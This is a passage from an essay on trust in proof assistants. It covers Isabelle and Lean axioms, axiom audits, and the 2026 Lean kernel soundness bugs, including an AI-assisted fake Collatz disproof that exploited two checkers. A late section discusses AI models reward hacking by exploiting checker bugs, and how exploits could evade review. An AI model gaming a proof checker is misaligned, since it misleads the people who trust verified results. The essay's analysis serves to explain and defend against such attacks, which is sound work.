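If c is true, then T contains only True, so it has exactly one element and c is false. If c is false, T has two elements, so c is true. Isabelle could therefore prove False.

A small kernel cannot prevent this if it applies its inference rules correctly to definitions that contradict each other. Dropping excluded middle would not have helped either. T has exactly one element if and only if c is true, so the third declaration makes c equivalent to ¬c, which is a contradiction in constructive logic too.

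Steven Obua had already found that Isabelle2005 hardly checked overloaded definitions, and from 2007 Isabelle's kernel tested them for circularity. But the test followed dependencies only from one constant to another, so it missed the cycle here, where the constant c depends on the type T and T depends on c. Kunčar and Popescu discovered this flaw in 2014. Their repair also tracks dependencies through types. It requires that no two definitions overlap and that no chain of dependencies goes on forever. They proved that definitions meeting these conditions cannot introduce a contradiction, though the proof needed a non-standard notion of model.

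The developers disagreed about whether this was a bug. Makarius Wenzel, one of the main developers, argued on the mailing list in September 2015 that the manual described type definitions as axioms, so users were responsible for avoiding nonsense. Nipkow replied that nobody wanted or needed this behaviour, that a solution had been available for a year, and that certification agencies were now worried. Nipkow had the better argument, since few people who see the word "definition" expect to be adding an axiom. Later that month Makarius (2015) announced in *definitional typedef* that type definitions would now be fully checked. *A Verified Cyclicity Checker* (2022) later gave a machine-checked treatment of the test for circular definitions.

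Flyspeck's graph classification predates the repair, but the flaw probably did not affect it. The classification is in the Archive of Formal Proofs, Isabelle's public collection, and Nipkow reported that Kunčar had found no circular definitions of this kind there or in Isabelle's own libraries. The rest of the Kepler proof uses HOL Light, which has no overloading.

Coq avoids this problem by treating an overloaded operation as an ordinary argument that the system fills in. Kunčar and Popescu explain that HOL cannot do the same, because its types cannot depend on such arguments. But Coq's richer types have risks of their own, as the flaw in its termination check showed.

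### Choosing between the designs

Counting axioms is a misleading way to compare the two systems, because Coq builds much more into its rules. The odd order proof uses no axioms, while HOL Light has three. In the 2015 discussion, Wenzel estimated that the critical parts of Coq were slightly larger than Isabelle's, and he gave HOL Light his top mark for small size. Someone who worries mainly about programming errors may reasonably prefer HOL Light's three well-understood axioms and very short kernel, especially since later projects have verified versions of that kernel.

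Gonthier and colleagues describe constructive logic as a restriction they accept in exchange for a checker that can calculate. The 5,000 processor-hours of arithmetic in HOL Light suggest that such calculation is a real advantage, but it doesn't strictly require giving up excluded middle. Isabelle's logic is classical, and its graph enumeration also runs as a program, though one must then trust the translation and the compiler. Bauer and Nipkow wrote the enumeration as a set of functions and proved it complete, so they didn't need to extract a program from a proof. Their approach is often more natural when the algorithm is already known.

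The main argument for a classical system is that mathematicians can follow existing books, which matters most in analysis. In finite group theory the adjustments were manageable, though the team still had to construct the algebraic numbers and find substitutes for some standard results. It is hard to say how much of the six years this took, because the team spent most of its effort on libraries that any system would have needed.

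A classical proof of the same theorem now exists, but it doesn't settle how much extra work a constructive proof takes. Reservoir's *odd-order* (2026), a Lean proof completed in July and written almost entirely by AI agents, uses Lean's standard axioms, including choice. Its 841,000 lines cover three textbooks and much else, so they aren't comparable to the 150,000 in Coq. The agents worked from the textbooks, but within days someone else produced another Lean proof by porting Gonthier's. A port from Rocq to Lean can keep every logical step, since constructive reasoning is also classically valid. Anyone moving a classical proof into Rocq without adding axioms would have to replace each use of excluded middle.

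## Lean: a constructive type theory used classically

Lean's basic rules are close to Rocq's and, like them, do not include excluded middle. Lean's library derives it from the axiom of choice, which Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes as optional. But the standard library, the tactics and Mathlib (the large library of mathematics that Lean's users maintain) all rely on choice freely, so a Lean proof can be classical without its author noticing.

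### Three axioms

Leaving out some details about types, Lean's three standard axioms are:

```
propext          : (a ↔ b) → a = b
Quot.sound       : r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b
Classical.choice : Nonempty α → α
```

The first axiom, propext, is propositional extensionality, which lets a proof replace any proposition with an equivalent one. Coq's users could once disprove this principle.

Quot.sound is an axiom about quotients. Given a type α and a relation r on it, Lean forms a new type Quot r, in which Quot.mk r a is the element that comes from a. Quot.sound makes Quot.mk r a and Quot.mk r b equal whenever r relates a to b. For example, if r relates numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 7, then 3 and 10 give the same element of Quot r. Lean's *Axioms and Computation* points out that without this axiom Quot r could be α itself, with no elements merged.

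Quotients also yield function extensionality, the principle that functions are equal if they agree on every input. If f and g agree on every input, they have the same image in the quotient of the function type by the relation "agrees on every input". We can apply an element of this quotient to an input, because related functions give the same output, so each element defines a function. The function defined by the image of f is f itself, and likewise for g. Since the two images are equal, f = g.

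The axiom `Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has an element and returns an element. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so the proof can't contain information about which element to return, and no program can implement the axiom. Lean makes users label a definition `noncomputable` if it uses the axiom to obtain data. Imperial College London's *The axiom of choice* notes that one can regard `Classical.choice` as much stronger than set theory's axiom of choice, because it chooses an element of every nonempty type at once.

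### Diaconescu's argument

HOL Light gets excluded middle from choice by Diaconescu's argument, and so does Lean. For any proposition p, the proof in Lean's library runs as follows:

1. Define two properties of propositions. Let U(x) mean "x = True or p", and let V(x) mean "x = False or p".
2. True has property U and False has property V, so we can use choice to pick a proposition u with property U and a proposition v with property V.
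3. U(u) says that u = True or p, and V(v) says that v = False or p. So either p holds, or u = True and v = False, in which case u ≠ v.
4. Suppose that p holds. Then U(x) and V(x) are true for every x, so propext gives U(x) = V(x), and function extensionality gives U = V. Choice therefore picks the same proposition for both, and u = v.
5. By step 3, either p holds or u ≠ v. If u ≠ v, then p is false, because by step 4 it would imply u = v. So p or ¬p.

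A constructivist would question the choice in step 4; no step cancels a double negation. A program that picked an element by inspecting the descriptions of U and V could return True for one and False for the other, even if both descriptions fit the same propositions. Classical.choice can't do this, because equal properties count as the same input, as do any two proofs that something has the property.

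Lean users can also combine excluded middle and choice to define a function that decides every proposition. This strong form of excluded middle contradicted Coq's old impredicative Set. The contradiction does not arise in Lean because only its type of propositions is impredicative.

### What an axiom audit prints

The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, searches the stored proof, the proofs of all the lemmas it uses, the lemmas behind those, and so on. It then lists every axiom it has found. Here is the output for three theorems:

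```
'Nat.add_comm' does not depend on any axioms
'usesByCases' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
'unfinished' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

The first two are examples from *Can you prove that a proof doesn’t use a specific axiom?* (2026). `Nat.add_comm` states that a + b = b + a for natural numbers, and `usesByCases` proves "P or ¬P" by splitting into cases. All three standard axioms appear because Diaconescu's argument uses all three.

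The third theorem, `unfinished`, has `sorry` where the proof should be. Lean accepts this placeholder with a warning and records it as the axiom sorryAx, which can prove any statement, so `unfinished` could state that 2 + 2 = 5. The editor shows a double check mark next to a theorem even if one of its lemmas contains `sorry`, according to The Lean Language Reference, but the audit detects the placeholder.

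Any other name in the list needs an explanation, because it usually belongs to an axiom that somebody added. Lean's *Axioms* gives an example of an axiom that looks harmless but makes Lean inconsistent. Under this axiom, if a function f transforms lists and works for elements of any type, then applying f and then changing each element gives the same result as changing each element and then applying f. This contradicts Lean's classical logic, which allows a definition to depend on whether an arbitrary proposition is true. We can therefore define an f that empties a list if its elements are natural numbers and otherwise leaves it alone.

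The audit shows which axioms a proof depends on, but not how it uses them. As *The δ-calculus* (2026) notes, excluded middle and the decidability of all propositions both appear as `Classical.choice`. The output is the same for a proof that only argues by cases and for one that makes infinitely many arbitrary choices. As in Metamath, the audit covers only the given proof, and the theorem may have another that needs fewer axioms.

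The audit also does not cover the kernel's built-in rules or bugs in the kernel. A tactic can even add a theorem that the kernel never checked, which is one reason The Lean Language Reference recommends replaying the stored proofs with a separate tool.

Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so a Lean theorem can't refer to a particular proof of another theorem and state that it doesn't use the axiom of choice. One could encode proofs as numbers and reason about those, but this would be extremely impractical. Developers who want to avoid an axiom can instead store the audit's expected output in their source code, so that the build fails if a library update changes the output.

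### Why the automation is classical

People who want to avoid the axiom of choice in Lean have to check which axioms their tactics use. The simplifier, `simp`, uses propext to replace equivalent statements and function extensionality to work under "for all". In 2022, when the developers discussed it, `by_cases` used excluded middle even for decidable propositions. In a July 2025 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, the mathematician Terence Tao noticed that a proof by induction about finitely many choices depended on the axiom of choice, though it shouldn't need it. Another user attributed this to `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities.

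*Synthetic Differential Geometry in Lean* (2026) reports that the tactic `grind` always uses proof by contradiction, so every proof it finds depends on the axiom of choice, as does any other proof that uses one of these. At one point, even writing the number 2 in an arbitrary ring introduced the axiom.

*Geometric Measurements of the Axiom of Choice in Neural Proof Embeddings* (2026) counts 171,522 of Mathlib's 471,260 declarations, or 36%, as dependent on Classical.choice. Among the 42,355 theorems whose proofs the study analysed, the share was 74%. These figures describe the recorded proofs, so they are weak evidence of how much of Mathlib could be constructive.

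The developers chose this policy deliberately. Rute (2022), in *Compartmentalization of axioms in Lean 4*, asked whether the new version of Lean would separate classical reasoning from the rest. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, said no. Earlier versions had automation that avoided the axioms, and he thought it had not been worth the time. He believed that most mathematicians and computer scientists do not care about constructive proofs, and that verifying software is hard enough already. He asked whether anyone would care if a proof that an internet security protocol was implemented correctly was constructive. He advised users who want constructive mathematics to consider Agda or Coq.

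Mario Carneiro, who has worked extensively on Lean's foundations, replied that removing unneeded axioms from a theorem's proof does not affect classical users. That is true of proofs, but Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, was worried about definitions, because one classical definition can split into several that are not constructively equivalent. He recalled a Mathlib definition that required v(a + b) to be at most the maximum of v(a) and v(b). An earlier version had said "at most v(a) or at most v(b)", because taking a maximum involves a case split. The library's contributors replaced the earlier version because it was so awkward to use.

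Reid Barton suggested in the same thread that the core library, at least, could avoid unnecessary uses of choice. People could then use Lean for theories that contradict excluded middle, such as synthetic differential geometry. This theory has numbers d with d² = 0 that we can't prove equal to 0, and every function on these numbers is a straight line. Excluded middle would let us define a function that is 0 at 0 and 1 at all the others, which is not a straight line. De Moura asked whether this was a real or hypothetical application, since somebody would have to review and maintain the changes.

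By 2026, *Synthetic Differential Geometry in Lean* was using a modified copy of Mathlib, because almost all of the library's results about sums depended on choice. De Moura's estimate of the demand still seems right, but the project also supports Carneiro's point. Mathlib has since accepted a repair that stops the number 2 from depending on choice, with no apparent disadvantage to classical users.

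### How strong Lean's theory is

In 2019 Carneiro proved that Lean's theory, with the three axioms, is consistent if and only if a certain extension of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with choice (ZFC) is. The extension adds, for each whole number n, the axiom that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals.

An inaccessible cardinal is an uncountable size κ that cannot be reached from smaller sizes by the usual operations of set theory. If a set is smaller than κ, so is the set of all its subsets, and the union of fewer than κ sets, each smaller than κ, is also smaller than κ. The size of the set of natural numbers has both properties, since a finite set has finitely many subsets and the union of finitely many finite sets is finite. These operations cannot reach the natural numbers' size from finite sizes, and they likewise cannot reach an inaccessible cardinal from the infinite sizes below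 it.

Lean needs such large sets because its types belong to an infinite sequence of universes, each of which is an element of the next. Carneiro interprets types as sets, and propositions as sets with at most one element. A universe must contain the result of every construction that Lean allows on its members, and the sets built below an inaccessible cardinal have this property. Any one proof uses only finitely many universes, so it needs only finitely many inaccessible cardinals.

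The assumption goes beyond ZFC. The sets of rank below an inaccessible cardinal satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, so if ZFC could prove that such a cardinal exists, it would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC can't do that unless it is inconsistent. Still, axioms asserting that inaccessible cardinals exist are among the weakest large-cardinal axioms that set theorists study, and nobody has found a contradiction in them.

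Most theorems in Lean probably don't need the extra strength, but this is hard to show for a particular proof. Buzzard, who is leading a project to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, insists in a 2025 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive that Andrew Wiles's original proof did not use inaccessible cardinals. He adds that Carneiro has thought about processing Lean proofs to remove them, but that this is difficult because universes appear everywhere in the theory.

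Consistency alone guarantees only Π₁ theorems. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino prove the stronger result that Lean and the extended set theory have exactly the same theorems about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Their example is the twin prime conjecture, which is not known to be equivalent to a Π₁ statement. If someone proved it in Lean, the extended set theory would prove it too, so a mathematician who accepts the inaccessible cardinals would have to accept the conjecture. They describe the extra assumption as "infinitely many" inaccessibles, but the result requires Carneiro's version, which has a separate axiom for each n. A single axiom that there are infinitely many would be stronger, because it would prove that Lean is consistent.

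These results concern a mathematical description of Lean, and the program has changed since 2019. Carneiro says in *Lean4Lean* that his consistency proof no longer applies directly to Lean 4, mainly because of two additions to the theory. One allows more complicated recursive types, such as trees whose nodes contain lists of trees. The other makes a record equal to the record rebuilt from its fields. Later work covers some of the changes.

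Dropping the three axioms might not make Lean any safer from contradiction. Carneiro suspects, but has not proved, that Lean has the same consistency strength without them, just as Heyting arithmetic has the same consistency strength as Peano arithmetic. Choice does not account for most of the strength, since *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) shows that a type theory of this kind with excluded middle but without choice proves that Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory is consistent.

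### Compiled evaluation

Lean can also prove some statements by calculation. For a decidable statement, such as 2 + 2 ≠ 5, the tactic `decide` runs the decision procedure according to the rules of the logic, and the kernel confirms that the answer is "true". This is slow for large calculations. The tactic `native_decide` compiles the procedure into machine code, runs it, and asserts the answer as an axiom.

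Anyone who believes a proof that uses `native_decide` has to trust Lean's compiler, the runtime system and the tools that generate the machine code, as well as the kernel. They also have to trust programmers' substitutions, because Lean allows a library to replace a function with a faster one in compiled code without a proof that the two agree. Suppose a library defines c as false but replaces it with true in compiled code. The kernel can prove c = false, `native_decide` can prove c = true, and anything follows from the two together.

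Excluded middle adds much less to the trusted base than `native_decide` does. It is one fixed principle, and Carneiro's model shows that it is consistent with the rest of the theory he studied. Each use of `native_decide` adds a claim about what a large program computed, and a single wrong answer makes the system inconsistent.

Until early 2026, the audit showed all these calculations as the same general axioms, including one called Lean.trustCompiler. Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up* that each calculation would get its own axiom, with a name that can be traced to the tactic that added it. Readers can now see how many compiled calculations a proof relies on and where they are.

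Some projects avoid compiled evaluation, including a check in Lean of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh conjecture that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. A number is powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice, as with 8 = 2³ and 9 = 3². *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10¹⁴* (Mian and Siddique, 2026) reports the check, which was done with the help of the AI system Claude.

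Suppose that n, n + 1 and n + 2 are all powerful. If n were even, either n or n + 2 would be divisible by 2 but not by 4, so n must be odd. Every odd powerful number has the form a²b³, so we can list all of them within the bound. Only seven pairs in the list differ by 2, and in each case the number between them is not powerful. The smallest pair is 25 and 27, and 26 is divisible by 2 but not by 4.

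The difficulty was getting the kernel to do the calculation. A single check up to 10⁸ took 12.6 seconds, but one up to 10⁹ ran out of memory. Mian and Siddique therefore split the work for two theorems, with bounds of 10¹² and 10¹⁴, into 3,524 pieces and gave a single proof that the pieces fit together. The kernel needed about 46 processor-hours. An ordinary program had already searched up to 10²², but its author never documented the method. The Lean proof covers a much smaller range but doesn't require readers to trust the search program. Readers who don't rerun the 46 processor-hours of checking still have to trust the published logs.

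The audit lists only the three standard axioms. Choice does little harm here, because the theorem is a Π₁ statement, so it is true if Lean's theory is consistent. If the proof had used `native_decide`, a compiler bug could have led Lean to accept the theorem even if it was false and Lean's theory was consistent.

### Should AI-written proofs be constructive?

Requiring an AI system's Lean proof to avoid Classical.choice would do little to address the usual reasons for distrusting such proofs. The Lean Language Reference treats unreviewed AI proofs as potentially malicious because they might exploit a bug or mislead readers about what they prove, and a constructive proof can do either. Banning sorryAx, compiled evaluation and custom axioms is more useful, and still allows all three standard axioms.

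Users who want a program from the AI system don't need a constructive proof either. They can ask for a function and a separate proof that it is correct. The proof can be classical because Lean discards it when compiling the function, as Rocq does during extraction. *Axioms* gives the example of a function that returns the next odd number, with a classical proof that the result is odd.

A constructive proof is useful when someone wants to apply the theorem in a setting where excluded middle fails. In Barton's example, a constructive theorem about abelian groups also holds for sheaves of abelian groups, which are, roughly, groups that vary from point to point over a space. A constructive proof may also contain a method the user wants to study, even though Lean does not automatically turn an existence proof into a program.

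For most other purposes, the restriction's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits. The AI system couldn't use `grind` and would have to find replacements for many of Mathlib's lemmas. Some of the library's definitions would also need constructive versions, and a theorem about a new definition might not be the one the user asked for.

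## The Lean kernel bug behind a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

In March 2026 Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, argued in *Who Watches the Provers?* that the known soundness bugs lay in features added on top of the basic logic, and that an independent kernel had caught each one. People were also using AI to search for such bugs. Tristan Stérin, for example, looked for proofs of `False` (⊥) in both Rocq and Lean. That July, Lean's kernel and an independent checker both accepted a proof that the Collatz conjecture is false.

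The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, we get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture says that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and mathematicians have failed to settle it for nearly a century. Lawrence Paulson announced the disproof as "sensational news" in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, and then explained that it was wrong.

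### Two bugs in one week

Lean's developers had fixed another soundness bug three days before the disproof appeared. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), dated 22 July. The kernel rejected ordinary definitions and theorems that contained free variables (placeholders that nothing defines), but it did not check for them in opaque declarations, whose definitions Lean hides from other proofs.

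An attacker needs a metaprogram to exploit the bug. Metaprograms, which include tactics, are programs that Lean runs while it processes a file. A malicious metaprogram that shares a process with the kernel can already get bad proofs accepted in cruder ways, so the developers did not consider the bug a new danger.

They recommend checking proofs that may be dishonest with comparator, a tool that carries out the strict procedure in Lean's manual. It runs metaprograms only in a sandbox and gives the kernel only an exported copy of the proof. This prevents exploits of Hulin's bug, but not of the one behind the Collatz disproof.

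Ramana Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance and published it on 25 July. The rest of this account comes from de Moura's postmortem, which skybrian quoted at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The bug did not depend on the Collatz procedure, and Kumar could have used it to prove the conjecture just as easily. The developers pushed a fix an hour after the report, Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and Lean 4.32.2 (2026) came out the same day.

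*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post signed by Max and Thomas, says that Kumar had found the bug and used it "cheekily" to help launch his company. The company uses Candle, a verified proof checker that Kumar co-wrote.

### The missing check

Lean users define most data types inductively, by listing the ways to build an element. In a nested definition, the type being defined appears inside another type, such as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees.

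The kernel handles a nested type by translating it into something simpler. For trees, it generates an auxiliary type, in effect a copy of List that holds only trees, and then treats the tree type and the copy as two types that refer to each other. The translation is safe only if the kernel has checked everything that the copy leaves out.

Some types have a parameter that their elements never use, which programmers call a phantom parameter. For instance, a type of measurements might have the unit as a parameter, although each measurement stores only a number. When the kernel translated a definition nested inside such a type, it dropped the phantom parameter from the copy, along with whatever expression the author had written in its place, and never checked that expression.

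Since Lean checks proofs by checking types, an ill-typed expression in the unchecked place could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`.

Nobody would do this by accident, because Lean's frontend, which translates source code for the kernel, checks the parameter and rejects the ill-typed expression. An attacker has to use a metaprogram to send the definition straight to the kernel. The kernel is usually relied on to catch errors from the rest of the system, but here the frontend catches an error that the kernel misses. Once the kernel has accepted the bad definition, the attacker needs no further tricks, because the definition is part of the exported proof, which is why comparator didn't help.

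The postmortem describes the problem as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory. Agda's problem in 2010, by contrast, was in the rules themselves. But the Lean bug involved nested types, where the theory was also least settled. They are one of the two additions that kept Carneiro's consistency proof from applying directly to Lean 4, and Thomas lists them among the last parts that Carneiro's project to verify a Lean checker has yet to formalise.

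### Axioms were not the problem

The false step in Kumar's proof relied on a faulty definition that the kernel accepted as an ordinary one because of a missing type check. An axiom audit would not have exposed it. The proof contained no `sorry`, so the audit would not have listed `sorryAx`, and exploiting the missing check requires no other axiom. The audit might have listed Lean's three standard axioms, but only because so much of the library uses them.

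A ban on excluded middle would have failed for the same reason. Constructive and classical users of Lean define data types in the same way, and the kernel skipped the same check for both. A proof of ⊥ also proves that 6 never reaches 1, even though 6 reaches 1 in eight steps. So requiring a constructive disproof to name a number that readers could test would not have stopped the kernel from accepting a false one.

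An axiom audit does catch some false proofs. In September the security company Trail of Bits published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), as a joke about the 13 million lines of Anthropic's recent formalisation. The proof exploits a function that cuts a piece out of a string. If the piece starts at an astronomically large position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. The tactic `native_decide`, which trusts compiled code, could therefore prove that the same piece was not empty. Lean's editor showed its usual check marks, but the audit listed a fourth axiom, whose name identified `native_decide` as the source. Anyone who accepts only the three standard axioms would have rejected this proof, but would have had no such reason to reject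 Kumar's.

### How two checkers failed on one proof

The independent checker that accepted the Collatz disproof was nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Accounts of why it failed conflict. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) blames "shared architectural blind spots". According to Lean's release notes, nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, and the details in the postmortem support this.

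nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had a different bug. Lean has expressions called projections, which extract one field from a record and mention the name of the record's type. nanoda did not verify that name. Jeremy Chen had already reported this, and the fix came a week before Gopinathan's report, but the disproof passed a version of nanoda from before the fix. In the place that the kernel ignored, Kumar's proof had an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it.

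The two bugs were unrelated, but the failures were not independent, because someone who wants to cheat can look for a bug in each checker and write one proof that exploits both. An honest mistake would get past both checkers only if it happened to trigger a bug in each, which is very unlikely when the bugs are unrelated. The kernel's bug made exploiting both unusually easy because the kernel ignored the expression completely, so the proof's author could choose it purely to fool the other program.

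Even if the checkers do not share a bug, as the manual assumes, a determined cheat can therefore still fool them if a single proof can exploit a different bug in each. A second checker still helps, because the cheat has to find two bugs instead of one, make them work together, and hope that nobody fixes either.

Checkers can also share a bug when part of one is ported from another. Carneiro's lean4lean is a separate program, written in Lean, but he ported its treatment of inductive types from the official kernel, so it lacked the same check. A port may catch coding errors in the original, but it will probably repeat any mistake in the method.

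### The fixes of August and September

After the Collatz case, the developers searched the kernel for similar problems. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 (10 August 2026) list five definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five could get past comparator unless the user also ran a checker such as nanoda. One was the phantom-parameter bug. In the other, the kernel sometimes failed to recognise that a type belonged to Prop, Lean's universe of propositions, when a complicated expression described the type's universe.

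Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September 2026, removed three more ways to prove `False`. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models.

The first concerned how the kernel decides by calculation whether two expressions are equal. Its test never confirms a false equation but can miss a true one, so it might confirm a = b and b = c but not a = c. To save time, the kernel kept expressions it had found equal in groups, and treated any two members of a group as equal. Whether it confirmed a = c could therefore depend on which comparisons it had made before. Although a and c really are equal, a carefully built input used this inconsistency to make the kernel generate a faulty recursor, the function that provides induction for a new data type. The recursor's type no longer agreed with its rule for calculating, which made it possible to prove `False`. An OpenAI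 agent later produced two different exploits.

The next bug involved extracting data from proofs. If Lean allowed this, one proof of a proposition could contain the number 0 and another the number 1, and because Lean treats the two proofs as equal, 0 would equal 1. The kernel has a check to prevent this, but when it could not determine whether something was a proof, it treated it as a non-proof and skipped the check.

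The remaining bug was in Lean's runtime system, not the kernel's own code, so even a kernel with no mistakes in its source code would have been vulnerable. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when none are left. The counter had 32 bits, and on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory an attacker could make it overflow, so that Lean freed an object still in use. Selsam's report extended this into a proof of `False`.

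Here is how the two other checkers fared:

| Bug | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom parameters (July) | Not affected, though an old version had a separate bug that Kumar's proof used | Affected |
| Grouped equalities (September) | Rejected both exploits | Not reported |
| Data from proofs (September) | Affected | Believed unaffected |
| Overflowing counter (September) | Not affected, since it does not use Lean's runtime | Not reported, but it runs on Lean's runtime |

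De Moura's claim in March, that every known bug had been caught by at least one independent kernel, more or less holds for these four cases, provided that the checkers are up to date and the belief about lean4lean is right. But different checkers caught different bugs. Someone who used only lean4lean as a second checker would have missed the July bug, and someone who used only nanoda would have missed one from September.

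His other point, about extension layers, looks weaker. Nested types are arguably such a layer, but deciding whether two expressions are equal and whether something is a proof are basic jobs for the kernel of a type theory like Lean's.

All three September bugs required deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources but hardly at all to people compiling their own. The new version also includes precautions against undiscovered bugs. The kernel now type-checks the recursors it generates. Lean also requires a recent version of GMP, the library it uses for large-number arithmetic, because bugs in older versions could lead to wrong results.

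### Do AI systems exploit such bugs unasked?

So far, the public cases in Lean all seem to involve people who wanted to find a bug or demonstrate one. Kumar knew he was using a bug. According to Lean's release notes, the September bugs were found through adversarial testing, in which people try to break the system.

The timing of the Collatz disproof is odd, though, because it exploited nanoda's bug so soon after Chen reported it. According to the postmortem, Kumar believes this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find the kernel bug had recently become available. If he is right, we should expect other people's models to find such bugs too. We can't tell from either explanation whether a model asked only for a proof would exploit one.

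Max, in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, thinks an AI model would exploit such a bug because of how AI companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Lean suits this because a program can check each answer. But a model that stumbles on a bug in the checker gets the reward without proving anything, and training then makes it more likely to use the bug again. Researchers call this reward hacking. Max says that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all its Lean bugs deliberately or noticed some when models cheated in training. The release notes suggest that deliberate testing found the three September bugs.

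Thomas, who reviews Lean metaprograms for a living, also expects AI systems to cheat. He and Max disagree about how long the cheating would go unnoticed, and they have bet $256 on it. Max wins if, within a year, somebody publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it for 48 hours or more before anyone finds the flaw. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong formal statement.

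Thomas mainly argues that an exploit has to get past more than the kernel. When the faulty definition in Kumar's proof is converted back into source code and run through Lean again, the frontend reports an error. A metaprogram could run this check on every definition in a suspicious proof. The code needed to bypass the frontend is also distinctive enough that even a text search may find it. He worries that a small exploit would be hard to spot in the 100 million lines of code an AI system can produce.

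Kumar's proof gives Thomas some support. Max himself reports that everyone who reviewed it, including the AI system Claude, could see that it was a cheat. But a disproof of a famous conjecture immediately makes people suspicious, and a false lemma that everybody expects to be true might get much less scrutiny.

### What the critics get right

DeMillo and Lipton also co-wrote the 1979 critique of machine-checked proofs that Pollack answered. They wrote their new paper in response to OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematical manuscripts, 162 of which came with proofs checked by Lean. It quotes Terence Tao, who called the preceding months the "summer of Lean soundness bugs", and contrasts this with the claim on Lean's home page that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness".

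The critics are right that the kernel did not guarantee absolute correctness, since it accepted a proof of `False` in July. De Moura makes a more modest claim in his postmortem. He writes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because Kumar needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both kernels.

DeMillo and Lipton also warn of a "Single Point of Collapse", in which one false lemma in a shared library could make every later result worthless. They expect most such flaws to go unnoticed as AI systems add more proofs than anyone can read. The danger is real for libraries that accept unreviewed contributions. But after a kernel bug is fixed, anyone can replay the whole library with the corrected kernel, which will reject any definition that relied on the bug. AI systems have also helped to find several of the bugs that the developers have now fixed.

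A proof checker is meant to make a proof's origin irrelevant, so the critics are wrong to include the language model that wrote a proof among the things its readers must trust. If the model also wrote the formal statement, somebody has to check that statement, but this is a separate problem that a better checker would not solve.

The developers have responded to the bugs with more checkers, more testing and more safeguards in the kernel. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, promised in the notes for Lean 4.32.2 to invest in independent kernels. The Lean Kernel Arena collects such kernels, and Thomas hopes that with enough of them, no single invalid proof could pass them all. Breitner's lean-inductive-models translates Lean's inductive types into simpler forms that a simpler checker could verify, and it rejected both exploits that OpenAI's agent produced. The bugs also prompted the development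 of con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own soundness.

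## con-leche: a proof checker that has itself been proved sound

Adding checkers and fixing bugs make it less likely that a false proof gets through, but they don't rule it out. A proof about the checker itself could rule it out. A checker is a program, so "this checker never accepts a proof of ⊥" is a precise statement about its behavior on every possible input, and people can try to prove it like any other theorem. In 2026 Joachim Breitner built con-leche, a checker for Lean proofs that comes with such a proof.

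### Breitner's first attempt

Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that he began the project because that summer's kernel bugs convinced him that Lean needed verified checkers. Carneiro was already working on one, Lean4Lean, but had not finished its theory, so Breitner tried to write what he calls a "verifying" checker.

A verified checker has been proved correct in advance for every input, while a verifying checker proves each acceptance correct as it runs. On 30 July Breitner explained his plan to Claude. The new program would combine a copy of nanoda with a small LCF-style kernel for set theory, and it would interpret every Lean expression e as a set, [e]. To simplify 2 + 2 to 4, it would have to prove in set theory that [2 + 2] = [4]. To conclude that 4 is a natural number, it would have to prove that [4] is a member of [Nat]. A bug in the copied nanoda code could then stop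 the program from finishing a proof, but could not make it accept a false one.

After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use. The set-theoretic proofs involved a lot of bookkeeping, and the program also had to repeat work. In Lean, the expression f(a) has a type only if f is a function and a belongs to its domain, but in set theory, [f(a)] may belong to the right set even if [f] is not a function. The program therefore had to check f and a again before it could simplify f(a). Breitner calls this extra work a "certification tax".

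He abandoned the program without announcing it, but considers it a crucial step towards con-leche because it produced lean-inductive-models as a by-product. This tool builds all of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones: equality, quotients, pairs, the natural numbers and a type with one element. It also proves, as ordinary Lean theorems, that the types it builds obey the rules that Lean's kernel would otherwise have to assume.

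### Sound relative to set theory

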